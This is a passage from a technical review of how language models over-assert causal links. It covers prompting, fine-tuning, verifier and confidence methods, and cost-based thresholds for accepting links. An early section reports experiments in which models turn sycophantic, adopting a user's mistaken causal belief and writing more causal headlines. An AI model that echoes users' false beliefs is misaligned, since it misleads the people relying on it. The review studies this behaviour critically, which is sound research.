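Models sometimes go along with a user's mistaken belief, a tendency known as sycophancy. In an early test of its effect on causal claims, *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?*, Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024) collected 100 research abstracts about coincidental correlations from a website devoted to the subject. They asked three models to act as journalists and write a newspaper headline for each abstract. In a second version of the prompt, the user wrongly assumed that the abstract described a cause and its effect.

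Without that assumption, 35% of GPT-4o-mini's headlines and 34% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's were causal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share was lower, close to the 22% that an earlier study found for press releases written by people. With the assumption, all three models wrote more causal headlines, and GPT-4o-mini's share rose the most, by 17% (presumably percentage points). Even with the assumption, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote fewer causal headlines than the other two did without it.

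Because only the user's belief changed, the experiment is good evidence that a stated belief can increase causal claims. It is weaker evidence about labelling, because exaggeration and wordplay are common in headlines, and a writer might follow a client's framing without sharing the belief. Carro and colleagues counted "Balloon Boy Meme Blows Up Fiji's Wind Power" as a direct causal claim. Most closed questions contain no opinion from the user, so this kind of sycophancy cannot explain the false positives on them. It could add false positives in practice, when someone asks a model to confirm a cause they already suspect.

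The group's later experiment removed the user's belief and gave the models data. For *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues wrote 1,000 lists of 20 to 100 patients, recording who had received a treatment and who had recovered. In each list, the recovery rate was the same with and without the treatment. The same three models rated the treatment's effectiveness from 0 (no effect) to 100 (total effectiveness).

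| Model | Average rating | Share of ratings at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 20.5% |

Some lists used invented names, such as "Glimber medicine" for "Drizzlemorn disorder", and these received slightly higher ratings, if anything. Knowledge of real drugs therefore can't explain the result.

The scale probably inflated the result, however. The correct answer was 0, the bottom of the scale, so any imprecision would count as belief that the treatment worked. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may avoid extreme values, and they describe the scale as running from 1 to 100, which excludes the correct answer. They also gave the models no lists in which the treatment worked, so GPT-4o-mini's average of 76 could mean that it inferred an effect from every list or that it gives high ratings in general. A yes-or-no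 question on a mix of working and useless treatments would have distinguished these explanations.

### Requests for practical advice

In the newest experiment, *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) argues that models stop being cautious about causal claims when a user wants a recommendation. In May 2026 he gave six business scenarios about adopting generative AI to GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each scenario had an academic version, which asked whether some data showed a causal effect, and an advisory version, which asked for help with a management decision. He ran each version ten times per model.

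An answer counted as cautious if it named a specific alternative explanation, such as a confounder or reverse causation. By this standard, 92–100% of the academic answers were cautious, compared with 7–18% of the advisory ones. The paper states that both versions gave the same statistics, but its appendix shows that five of the six advisory prompts contained none.

The academic version of the workforce reduction scenario includes a correlation of 0.61 between AI spending and job cuts, and a question about whether AI caused the cuts. The advisory version is a question about how to structure a proposal to use AI to reduce staff, and includes no data. Okumura describes the statistics as shared background, but every trial was a separate session, so the models did not have them when answering the advisory version. Their failure to question the correlation there isn't evidence that they would ignore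 one included in the prompt.

Only the scenario on report-writing speed repeats its main figure, a 40% reduction in time, in the advisory version. The table lists that scenario separately and gives the number of cautious answers. The last column comes from a second run of all six advisory prompts.

| Model | Academic, six scenarios | Advisory with the figure, one scenario | Advisory without figures, five scenarios | Advisory, after a request to reconsider |
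|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 of 60 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 50 | 56 of 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 60 of 60 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 50 | 59 of 60 |
| GPT 5.5 | 60 of 60 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 50 | 60 of 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 of 60 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 50 | 44 of 60 |

When the advisory prompt included the evidence, three of the four models were cautious every time, but Gemini 3.1 Pro often was not. Okumura attributed the different results in this scenario to its wording, since the user asks "How should we judge this?" and has not already decided what to do. That may be right, but this is also the only advisory prompt with data, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Adding the statistics to the other five advisory prompts would separate them.

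The paper also tests too few scenarios. Ten runs of one prompt mostly measure how consistently a model responds to that prompt. The very small p-values were calculated as if all 120 answers per model, 60 academic and 60 advisory, were independent, but the comparison rests on six pairs of prompts. All the prompts were in Japanese and about one business topic, and Okumura notes that medicine and finance remain untested.

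Claude Opus 4.7 graded all 480 answers, including its own. Okumura checked 50 of them without seeing the grades and agreed on 90%, but all 50 were Opus 4.7's own advisory answers. Even so, the grader would have to be wrong most of the time to turn similar behaviour into 1 cautious answer out of 200 in one group and 235 out of 240 in another. A bigger problem is that the grades can miss practical forms of caution. An answer that advised trying the software in one department first could be graded as incautious if it did not name a confounder or call for a comparison group.

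In the second run, Okumura followed each advisory answer with one sentence: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." Of the answers that had not been cautious, between 71% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 100% (GPT 5.5) became cautious. The models can evidently list alternative explanations when asked, even if they leave them out of a business plan. But the request mentions causal relationships, which the grader was also looking for. Okumura did not try a neutral request such as "please think again", so the effect of a second attempt can't be separated from the effect of the hint.

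None of the scenarios contained evidence strong enough to support a causal conclusion, so a model that raised confounders in response to every question, even one about a well-run randomised trial, would have scored perfectly. The reconsideration prompt clearly makes models more hesitant about causes, but a test would need to include both good and bad evidence to show whether the prompt helps models tell them apart.

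## Experiments that try to make models label more cautiously

A method can make a model assert fewer causal links by raising its threshold (how plausible a link must seem before the model answers "yes") or by improving its discrimination between true and false links. Both can raise precision, but raising the threshold alone lowers recall. Most changes to a prompt's wording mainly shift the threshold. Breaking the question into parts and training on labelled pairs have also improved discrimination, though most of the resulting systems still assert more false links than true ones.

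### Separating the two effects

Mean accuracy does not fully separate them. It tends to fall when a model leans strongly towards either answer, even if the model's discrimination stays the same. Signal detection theory, the study of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, has a measure that allows for this, called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(recall) + z(specificity)

z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The formula assumes that a model gives every pair a hidden plausibility score and answers "yes" above some threshold. If the scores of causal and non-causal pairs form two bell curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between their centres, and moving the threshold does not change it. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, while 84% recall with 84% specificity gives about 2. Real scores may not fit these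 curves, so small differences in d′ mean little.

### Changing the prompt

Gao and colleagues tested text-davinci-003 on EventStoryLine with many different prompts. The table adds d′ and the precision each result implies at a base rate of 17.7%.

| Prompt | Recall | Specificity | Precision | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 74.4% | 67.7% | 33% | 1.1 |
| With the words "one-step" | 44.4% | 91.7% | 53% | 1.2 |
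| Counterfactual question | 98.5% | 0.8% | 18% | −0.2 |
| Using "give rise to" | 90.8% | 53.7% | 30% | 1.4 |
| Using "in order to" | 70.1% | 60.9% | 28% | 0.8 |
| 2 causal and 4 non-causal examples | 98.4% | 18.2% | 21% | 1.2 |
| 40 causal and 20 non-causal examples | 86.1% | 59.1% | 31% | 1.3 |
| 4 causal and 48 non-causal examples | 71.7% | 77.0% | 40% | 1.3 |
| 4 causal and 2 non-causal examples, with reasoning | 97.1% | 41.1% | 26% | 1.7 |

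The wording "one-step" was meant to reduce false "yes" answers, and it did so almost entirely by raising the model's threshold for saying "yes". Recall fell by 30 points, specificity rose by 24, and d′ hardly changed. Gao and colleagues likewise concluded that the wording did not improve the model's reasoning. Precision still rose by 20 points, because the model dropped three quarters of its false positives but only two fifths of its true positives. A threshold shift can therefore be useful, but higher precision alone does not show that a model reads better.

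The counterfactual prompt, based on the idea that an effect would not have happened without its cause, had the opposite result, with the model answering "yes" to nearly every pair. Gao and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate counterfactual reasoning.

Small sets of worked examples also led to more "yes" answers, even when most of the examples were non-causal. With one causal and four non-causal examples, specificity fell to 27%. Of the nine sets that Gao and colleagues tried without written reasoning, only the one with 48 non-causal examples raised text-davinci-003's specificity above its level with the plain question. With that set, specificity rose by nine points and recall fell by less than three, so the model probably became slightly better at telling causal from non-causal cases, although Gao and colleagues describe the result as a gain on one class at the expense of the other.

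Examples with written reasoning gave the highest d′ in the table, but their mean accuracy was 69%, two points lower than with the plain question. Because d′ rose while accuracy fell, this is weak evidence of an improvement. Adding only "Let's think step by step" reduced accuracy to 33% on causal pairs and 42% on non-causal ones. Both figures are worse than guessing, and unusable answers may be part of the reason.

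These results come from a 2022 model. Okumura made much newer models more hesitant by asking them to reconsider, but his experiment could not show whether they got better at telling real causal links from spurious ones.

### Asking about time, necessity and sufficiency separately

*Zero-Shot Event Causality Identification via Multi-source Evidence Fuzzy Aggregation* proposes a method called MEFA, which replaces the single question with several narrower ones. For each pair of events, it works as follows:

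1. The model gives probabilities for the time order: the first event came before the second, after it, or at the same time.
2. It gives probabilities for necessity: the first event was a precondition of the second, the reverse, or neither.
3. It gives probabilities for sufficiency: the first event was enough to bring about the second, the reverse, or neither.
4. It rates how strongly the events depend on each other. Within a sentence, it also picks out causal words such as "because". Across sentences, it checks whether the two mentions refer to the same event.
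5. A formula combines the answers into one score for each direction. MEFA asserts a link in the direction with the higher score, provided that score reaches a threshold.

The scores for the first event as the cause start from simple differences:

time score = P(before) + P(same time) − P(after)

necessity score = P(precondition) − P(neither)

sufficiency score = P(sufficient) − P(neither)

One test sentence reports that a tender offer "will be followed by the sale" of a company's assets, and the reference label for "offer" and "sale" is non-causal. Suppose a model is certain that the offer came first, but gives only a 20% probability that it was a precondition for the sale and 70% that neither event was a precondition for the other. The time score would be 1, but the necessity score would be −0.5. A plain question doesn't record that doubt separately. On this sentence, the plain prompt, worked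 examples and step-by-step reasoning all produced a false causal link, while MEFA did not.

MEFA combines the three scores with a Choquet integral, a weighted sum in which the weight of each piece of evidence depends on which others accompany it. Evidence that agrees therefore counts for more. MEFA then multiplies the result by a weight for dependence, which is 1 if the model rated the dependence "strong" and 0.2, at the initial setting, if it rated it "medium". Causal wording adds a fixed bonus.

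The next table compares MEFA with the plain question for pairs within sentences. Each cell gives precision and then recall.

| Model | Causal-TimeBank, plain | Causal-TimeBank, MEFA | EventStoryLine, plain | EventStoryLine, MEFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.4% / 77.8% | 38.7% / 65.7% | 31.1% / 64.7% | 37.2% / 76.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.3% / 71.0% | 23.4% / 89.5% | 34.0% / 95.0% | 44.6% / 85.1% |
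| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.5% / 69.8% | 42.5% / 68.6% | 36.6% / 62.3% | 47.1% / 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.2% / 76.0% | 48.8% / 42.5% | 22.7% / 90.0% | 37.5% / 75.5% |

Precision rose in all eight cases. Recall also rose in three of them, which a higher threshold cannot explain. Both also rose for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 on pairs across sentences, where GPT-4o-mini's precision went from 5% to 25% and its recall from 37% to 54%. MEFA therefore seems to help some models distinguish causal pairs from non-causal ones. For DeepSeek-R1 on Causal-TimeBank, much of the gain could come from a higher threshold, since recall fell by 34 points.

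The Causal-TimeBank figures are unstable. They are averages over five random samples, each containing a tenth of the dataset and only about 30 causal pairs. GPT-4o-mini's average precision and recall would give an F1 of 49%, but its average F1 was 34%, so precision or recall must have varied widely between samples.

Removing one question at a time shows what each contributes. On EventStoryLine, averaged over six models, removing the dependence rating lowered precision from 39.5% to 33.3% and raised recall from 69.0% to 74.2%, as a lower threshold for labeling a pair causal would. Removing the necessity question lowered both precision, to 37.5%, and recall, to 62.5%, so that question seems to help the models distinguish causal pairs from non-causal ones.

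A stricter version of the method used definite answers instead of probabilities and asserted a link only if every answer supported it. With Qwen2.5-32B on EventStoryLine, this lowered recall from 95% for the plain question to 39% and raised precision by only one point, to 35%. Randomly discarding three in five of the plain question's "yes" answers would have given almost the same result. With GPT-4o-mini, the strict rule lowered both precision and recall. Each extra condition gives the model another chance to reject a true link by mistake, so strictness helps only if the answers are reliable.

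### Choosing better examples

In *SERE*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to make worked examples more useful by choosing different ones for each pair. Two news items about rain and roads may share most of their words even though only one describes a cause, so their method, also called SERE, looks for labelled examples with a similar structure.

SERE compares examples with the new pair of events in three ways. It finds the shortest path between the two events in ConceptNet, a network of everyday concepts, and counts the edits that would turn one pair's path into the other's. It does the same with diagrams of the sentences' grammar. A language model also sorts each pair into a causal pattern, such as a direct link or a chain through a third event, and SERE keeps only examples with a matching pattern. The prompt then includes the best causal example and the best non-causal one.

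Hao and colleagues give conflicting rules for the last step. They set the pattern of every non-causal example to "No", but they also require the pattern to match that of the new pair. Taken literally, these rules would almost never supply one example of each kind.

The table gives precision and recall with a basic prompt and with SERE. The d′ values assume the base rates of the usual test versions.

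| Model and dataset | Basic prompt | SERE | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, EventStoryLine | 28.4% / 82.9% | 48.3% / 51.5% | 1.1 → 1.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Causal-TimeBank | 5.4% / 80.5% | 13.8% / 36.3% | 0.7 → 1.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, MAVEN-ERE | 23.1% / 91.5% | 34.5% / 54.6% | 1.0 → 0.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, EventStoryLine | 24.0% / 80.8% | 36.5% / 59.3% | 0.7 → 1.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Causal-TimeBank | 4.7% / 95.6% | 9.9% / 69.9% | 0.9 → 1.2 |
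| Gemini 1.5 Pro, MAVEN-ERE | 21.2% / 95.1% | 29.9% / 60.2% | 1.0 → 0.8 |

SERE raised precision and lowered recall in every case. The models' ability to tell real causal links from spurious ones seems to have improved somewhat on two datasets and worsened on MAVEN-ERE, so most of the gain in precision comes from a higher threshold for labelling a link as causal. On EventStoryLine, GPT-4o-mini with SERE scored close to text-davinci-003 prompted with the words "one-step". Hao and colleagues acknowledge that SERE misses more real links, but argue that the trade-off suits "risk-sensitive scenarios".

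Part of SERE's benefit came simply from including examples in the prompt. On EventStoryLine, GPT-4o-mini's F1 was 42.3% with the basic prompt, 46.6% with randomly chosen examples and 49.9% with SERE. Raising the number of examples from two to six lowered SERE's score to 47.1%.

Dr.ECI has the model look for intermediate events before it judges the pair. With GPT-4o-mini, this raised both precision and recall on all three datasets, but precision rose by only about three points on each. On EventStoryLine, Dr.ECI reached 31% precision and 90% recall, for a d′ of 1.5. It discriminated better than SERE but, unlike SERE, kept a low threshold for labeling a pair causal. Dr.ECI also needs a capable model, as its failure with Qwen2.5-1.5B showed.

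Hao and colleagues ran a second test in which SERE's precision on Causal-TimeBank was 84%, compared with 10–14% in the first. For this test they followed an earlier study and made non-causal pairs by matching events and sentences at random. Such pairs are much easier to reject than two events that a reporter mentioned together, so the 84% is weak evidence of SERE's precision on ordinary documents.

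### Training small models on written reasoning

Zhao and Yan fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama3.2-1B on explanations of why event pairs in EventStoryLine were or were not causal. Qwen3-235B wrote two sample explanations, which Llama3.1-8B used as examples to write explanations for thousands of pairs. Zhao and Yan kept the ones that reached the correct answer. Each small model then rephrased these explanations before being trained on them.

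They tested the models on news topics that were not in the training data. The precision figures below are calculated from the 3,184 causal and 14,814 non-causal test pairs.

| Model and training | Recall | Specificity | Causal hallucination rate | Mean accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, none | 94.7% | 11.2% | 84 | 53.0% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, yes/no labels only | 90.1% | 23.4% | 67 | 56.7% | 20% |
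| Qwen2.5-1.5B, explanations as first written | 68.2% | 44.8% | 23 | 56.5% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, rewritten explanations | 69.1% | 62.9% | 6 | 66.0% | 29% |
| Llama3.2-1B, none | 93.8% | 17.4% | 76 | 55.6% | 20% |
| Llama3.2-1B, explanations as first written | 64.1% | 46.9% | 17 | 55.5% | 21% |
| Llama3.2-1B, rewritten explanations | 68.0% | 58.9% | 9 | 63.4% | 26% |

(For Qwen2.5-1.5B with explanations as first written, the paper gives a causal hallucination rate of 23 in one place and 30 in another.)

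Training on the original explanations removed most of the bias but barely improved discrimination. Llama3.2-1B's causal hallucination rate fell by 59 points while its mean accuracy stayed the same. Training on the rewritten explanations did improve discrimination, raising mean accuracy by 8 points for Llama3.2-1B and 13 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Zhao and Yan suggest that a small model learns more easily from text that resembles its own output.

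Precision was still low after training. Qwen2.5-1.5B produced about 3,020 correct links and 13,150 false ones before training, and 2,200 correct and 5,500 false afterwards, or five false links for every two correct ones. To reach 50% precision at the same recall, the model would need a specificity of 85% rather than 63%.

The training carried over to other datasets. On Causal-TimeBank, the causal hallucination rate fell from 85 to 11 and mean accuracy rose from 52% to 67%, but precision would rise only from 4% to 7%.

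Zhao and Yan also gave the trained models a hint that contradicted the correct answer for each pair. Mean accuracy fell by only about three points. The models had evidently learned to rely on more than the hint, although Zhao and Yan did not run the same test on the untrained models.

The selection of explanations may have limited the gain. The sizes of the training sets imply that Llama3.1-8B produced a usable correct explanation for about 85% of the causal pairs but only 43% of the non-causal ones in the first round. The training data therefore lacked the non-causal pairs that the model wrongly accepted, which a more cautious labeller most needs to learn from.

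Longer explanations also seemed to help. In preliminary tests, the causal hallucination rate was 60 after training on explanations averaging 242 tokens (words or parts of words), 35 with 317 tokens and 31 with 482. But Qwen2.5-7B generated the shortest set and Llama3.1-8B the other two, so the drop from 60 to 35 could also be due to the change of model.

### Training a separate checker

Systems that treat the language model's answer as a suggestion gain much more precision. In *Suggest-Verify-Revise*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek to score each pair for meaning, causal role, dependence and time order, and combined these scores with information about which mentions refer to the same event. A trained checker judged whether each proposed link fits the order of the whole story, and the system revised its graph of links over several rounds.

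For causal links within sentences in EventStoryLine, DeepSeek-V3.2 alone had a precision of 33.3% and a recall of 66.7%, while the full system had 79.0% and 66.8%. The full system made about one false positive for every four correct links, compared with two for every correct link from DeepSeek-V3.2 alone, without missing more links. On Causal-TimeBank, precision rose from 6% to 67%, but recall fell from 87% to 63%.

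The language model contributed little to this result. When Su and colleagues removed its suggestions, the F1 over all EventStoryLine pairs fell only from 65.0% to 63.1%. Most of the improvement must therefore come from the parts trained on labelled data. Those parts may also have learned the annotators' habits, so the precision may not hold for documents labelled under other rules.

### Confidence and agreement

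A user could also keep only the links that a model is sure of, if its confidence were reliable. Kumar and colleagues tested four signs of confidence on their six causal graphs:

- the score from 0 to 100 that the model stated with its answer
- the probability that the model assigned internally to "yes" or "no"
- the share of five differently worded prompts that led to the same answer
- the share of models that gave the same answer to one prompt

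They measured discrimination with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A confidence measure no better than chance scores 0.5. Their calibration error is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

| Sign of confidence | AUROC, small / large models | Calibration error, small / large models |
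|---|---|---|
| Stated score | 0.36 / 0.45 | 0.229 / 0.205 |
| Internal probability | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.226 / 0.217 |
| Agreement between prompts | 0.66 / 0.77 | 0.038 / 0.016 |
| Agreement between models | 0.69 / 0.70 | 0.019 / 0.024 |

Wrong answers tended to have higher stated confidence scores than correct ones. This would happen if models gave higher scores with "yes" than with "no", because most "yes" answers were wrong and most "no" answers were right. When answering "no", some models may also have given the probability of a link instead of their confidence in the answer. Requiring a score of at least 80 would still have kept nearly four fifths of the false positives that had a readable score.

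Better calibration alone would not change which links a model asserts. Kumar and colleagues rescaled the internal probabilities of two models, which reduced the calibration error for Gemma-4-31B. The rescaling did not turn any "yes" into a "no", and it hardly changed the AUROC.

Agreement between prompts was more useful. For the large models, requiring at least four of the five prompts to agree removed 44.7% of the asserted links and raised precision from 0.250 to 0.331, while F1 fell only slightly, from 0.314 to 0.310. For every 100 asserted links, the rule discards about 38 false ones and 7 correct ones. About 15% of the discarded links were correct, so agreement does help to identify the weaker ones, but two thirds of the remaining links are still false.

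Kumar and colleagues caution that the advantage of agreement over the other signs was not statistically significant, with a lowest adjusted p-value of 0.1875. But the test had almost no chance of finding a difference, because with six graphs and a correction for six comparisons, 0.1875 is the lowest value it can produce, and only when one method beats another on every graph. The result is therefore only weak evidence against agreement, and a reason to test more graphs.

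### Leaving doubtful pairs undecided

Conservative labelling also allows the answer "uncertain", but there appears to be no published test of that answer on the three event datasets. The closest result is discouraging. When Huntington-Klein and Murray offered "Not sure" in their confounder test, its position in the list of options changed many of the models' answers.

If a program treats "uncertain" as "not causal", adding the "uncertain" answer only raises the threshold for calling a pair causal. The extra answer helps if those pairs are handled differently, for example if a person reads them. In the illustration above, marking the 45 discarded links "uncertain" would preserve the 7 correct ones, but a reviewer would have to read six or seven links on average to find each one.

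Li and Russo (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, tested a form of abstention on named variables. They asked a model which causal directions a graph must contain and which it cannot, and told it to leave out any uncertain relation. They repeated the prompt five times and kept only the directions that appeared in all five answers.

The 54 test graphs, with 5, 10 or 15 variables each, contain 5,760 ordered pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a unanimous answer for only 476 of them (about 8%), and GPT-5 mini for only 129 (about 2%).

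Li and Russo then combined Gemini's answers with statistical tests on simulated data. Gemini could set the direction of a link that the data supported but could not add new links. The table gives precision and recall for the finished graphs.

| Variables in the graph | Data only | Data and unanimous answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71% / 62% | 88% / 76% |
| 10 | 72% / 54% | 79% / 57% |
| 15 | 76% / 55% | 79% / 57% |

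Both measures rose at every size, so the few answers that remained added information. A different method, which built the graphs from a language model's answers alone, had a precision of 44% with 15 variables. The conditions were favourable, however, because the language model that wrote the variable descriptions had access to information about the true graph, though it was instructed not to reveal any links.

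A unanimous answer can also be wrong. Repeating the same prompt filters out answers that vary by chance, but not mistakes the model makes every time. Li and Russo's system treated each surviving answer as a fixed constraint and discarded statistical results that conflicted with it. Where the unanimous answers were poor and the statistical evidence was good, adding those answers lowered the F1 of the finished graph by 0.12 on average.

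## When a false causal link costs more than a missed one

A method that reports fewer false links but misses more real ones is an improvement only if the false links it removes would do more harm than the additional missed ones. People who put precision first assume this is true in high-stakes work, where someone may act on a false cause. Hao and colleagues recommend SERE for this reason but don't estimate the harm from either kind of error. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) goes further, proposing that language models may assist causal discovery but should not decide which links exist. In its tests, models with higher recall often had lower precision.

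*A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (Johnson and Hyland-Wood, 2024) sorts uses of language models by the precision and recall they need. It lists legal work as needing high precision and moderate to high recall, and medical diagnosis as needing high precision and recall. If a model cannot deliver both, the user has to choose between them, and decision theory has a rule for that choice.

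### The cost rule

Suppose that a false link costs a, a missed link costs b, and correct answers cost nothing. Let p be the probability that a given pair is causal. Asserting the link is a mistake only if the pair is non-causal, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × a. Leaving the link out has an expected cost of p × b. Asserting it is cheaper when (1 − p) × a < p × b, or:

p > a / (a + b)

If a false link and a missed link are equally harmful, the threshold for accepting a link is a 50% probability that it is real. The threshold rises to 90% if a false link is nine times as harmful as a missed one, and falls to 10% if the reverse is true.

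Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives a general version in which correct answers can also have costs or benefits. Write C for the cost of each of the four outcomes:

threshold = (C(FP) − C(TN)) / (C(FP) − C(TN) + C(FN) − C(TP))

Elkan points out that multiplying the harm of every outcome by the same number leaves the best decision unchanged. Caution about accepting links therefore requires a reason to think that false links are worse than missed ones, not just high stakes. If a false link and a missed link in a patient's record are each a hundred times as harmful as the same errors in a news archive, the best threshold for accepting a link is the same in the record and the archive.

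Elkan also warns against measuring gains and losses from different baselines. Suppose an analyst values a correct link at 1 and puts the harm of a false one at 2, both compared with having no link. The threshold is 2 / (2 + 1), or 67%. If the analyst also subtracts 1 for each missed link, they count the benefit of a correct link twice, once as a gain and once as a loss, and the threshold falls to 50%.

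The harm from an error can differ from link to link. In Elkan's example of card fraud, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount, so the right threshold depends on that amount. Even within one collection of documents, a link from a drug to a death might need a higher threshold than a link from rain to a delayed train.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the same algebra to general questions. It proposes telling a model to answer only if its confidence exceeds t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t / (1 − t) points. At a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3.) The paper argues that reducing false statements requires giving more weight to the accuracy of a model's claims than to completeness. It also acknowledges that a penalty based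 on real harm would be impractical for a general test, because the harm depends on the application and the user.

A penalty built into training has the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) explains that a fixed penalty for wrong answers sets a fixed confidence threshold. With a penalty of 1, a model learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% confident, which is too often for a user who needs 90% confidence.

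### Getting the probability right

The rule works only if p is accurate, and models' stated confidence scores are poor estimates of it. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that a related rule for withholding answers stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors. Even a model with useful confidence may apply a threshold badly. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 27B weighted its own confidence only about two thirds as heavily as the threshold in the instructions, which made it somewhat too cautious.

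A probability that is accurate for one collection can also be wrong for another with a different base rate. Elkan derives a correction, which is simplest in odds:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

If a model correctly assigns a pair a 70% probability of being causal at EventStoryLine's base rate of 17.7%, the same evidence gives only 31% at Causal-TimeBank's base rate of 3.9%. If a false link and a missed one are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, so the link would be accepted in the first dataset and rejected in the second. This correction assumes that causal pairs look alike in both datasets and that non-causal pairs do too, which is doubtful here because the annotators used different definitions of a cause.

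Elkan advised choosing the cut-off for one older type of classifier by trial on labelled examples. This also makes sense for a language model whose probabilities are inaccurate but which ranks pairs in roughly the right order. A user would try several cut-offs on a labelled sample of their own documents and keep the one with the lowest total cost.

### The minimum precision for a set of links

Most users receive a list of links without reliable probabilities. They can still apply the rule to the list as a whole. If a list of n links has precision P, acting on it instead of ignoring it saves n × P × b in misses and adds n × (1 − P) × a in false links. The list is worth acting on only if:

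P > a / (a + b)

If a false link does nine times as much harm as a miss, precision must therefore be at least 90%. None of the event-pair methods described above reached that level. SERE's precision with GPT-4o-mini on EventStoryLine was 48%, so even if a false link does only as much harm as a miss, ignoring SERE's output would do less harm than acting on all of it. This seriously weakens the claim that SERE suits risk-sensitive uses. The trained checker by Su and colleagues reached 79% on the same dataset, which is enough if a false link does up to 3.8 times as much harm as a miss.

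A list of links can meet the minimum precision overall even if one group of links falls below it. For example, a list of 80 links with 95% precision and 20 with 40% has an overall precision of 84%. It passes a minimum of 80%, but dropping the 20 weaker links would reduce the total harm from false and missed links.

### An example with 1,000 pairs

The "one-step" prompt that Gao and colleagues tried on text-davinci-003 made the model less likely to call a pair causal, but not much better at telling causal pairs from non-causal ones. The counts below apply the measured recall and specificity to 1,000 pairs, of which 177 are causal. The first and last rows show what happens without a model. Ratios in the text come from unrounded counts.

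| Policy | True links | Misses | False links | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assert every pair | 177 | 0 | 823 | 823a |
| Plain prompt | 132 | 45 | 266 | 45b + 266a |
| "One-step" prompt | 79 | 98 | 68 | 98b + 68a |
| Assert nothing | 0 | 177 | 0 | 177b |

Moving from the plain prompt to the cautious one adds 53 misses and removes 198 false links. The change pays for itself if 198a is greater than 53b, which means that a false link must cost at least 0.27 times as much as a miss. Moving from the cautious prompt to asserting nothing loses 79 true links and removes 68 false ones, so it pays once a false link costs more than about 1.15 misses. The same comparison for every pair of neighbouring rows shows which policy is cheapest at each cost:

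| Cost of a false link, in misses | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|
| Below 0.08 | Assert every pair |
| 0.08 to 0.27 | Plain prompt |
| 0.27 to 1.15 | "One-step" prompt |
| Above 1.15 | Assert nothing |

The cautious prompt is the best choice even when a false link is only a third as harmful as a miss, because only about 21% of the plain prompt's extra links are correct. But the cautious prompt is useful only over a narrow range of relative harms. If a false link is nine times as harmful as a miss, using it would be worse than having no labeller. To reach 90% precision with the same recall, the model would need a specificity of 98.9%, up from 91.7%.

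The base rate in this example is approximate. Gao and colleagues' accuracy figures imply that about 18% of the pairs were causal in the plain prompt's test, but only about 15% in the "one-step" prompt's test. At 15.4%, the two upper boundaries fall from 0.27 and 1.15 to 0.23 and 0.97. The effect is much larger at Causal-TimeBank's lower base rate. If the "one-step" prompt had the same recall and specificity there, asserting nothing would do less harm than using the prompt once a false link was more than about 0.22 times as harmful as a missed one.

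### Why F-scores can mislead

Researchers often express a preference for precision or recall through a weighted version of F1, called F-beta:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

A β above 1 favours recall, and a β below 1 favours precision. The formula is easier to compare with the cost rule when written with counts:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × TP / ((1 + β²) × TP + β² × FN + FP)

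In this form, a miss has β² times the weight of a false link. F2 gives a miss four times the weight of a false link, and F0.5 gives it a quarter of the weight. The two measures rank the prompts in opposite orders:

| Prompt | F0.5 | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37% | 46% | 60% |
| "One-step" | 51% | 49% | 46% |

Someone who reports only F1 has made a choice about how much false links matter relative to missed ones, usually without saying so. Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023), in *A Review of the F-Measure*, trace the measure to a 1979 book on information retrieval, the study of search systems, and find that many later papers in other fields use it without giving a reason. They consider its rationale weak for classification because it ignores true negatives. That objection matters less for causal labelling, where few users care how many unrelated pairs a model correctly left out.

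A more practical weakness of F-beta is that it does not show when a labeller is worse than one that asserts no links. F0.5 counts a false link as heavily as four misses. With that weighting, the "one-step" prompt's errors are equivalent to 372 misses, while asserting nothing produces only 177. Yet the prompt gets an F0.5 of 51%, and asserting nothing gets zero because it yields no true positives. F-beta is useful for comparing two labellers that are both good enough to use, but deciding whether they are requires the minimum precision.

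### Passing doubtful pairs to a person

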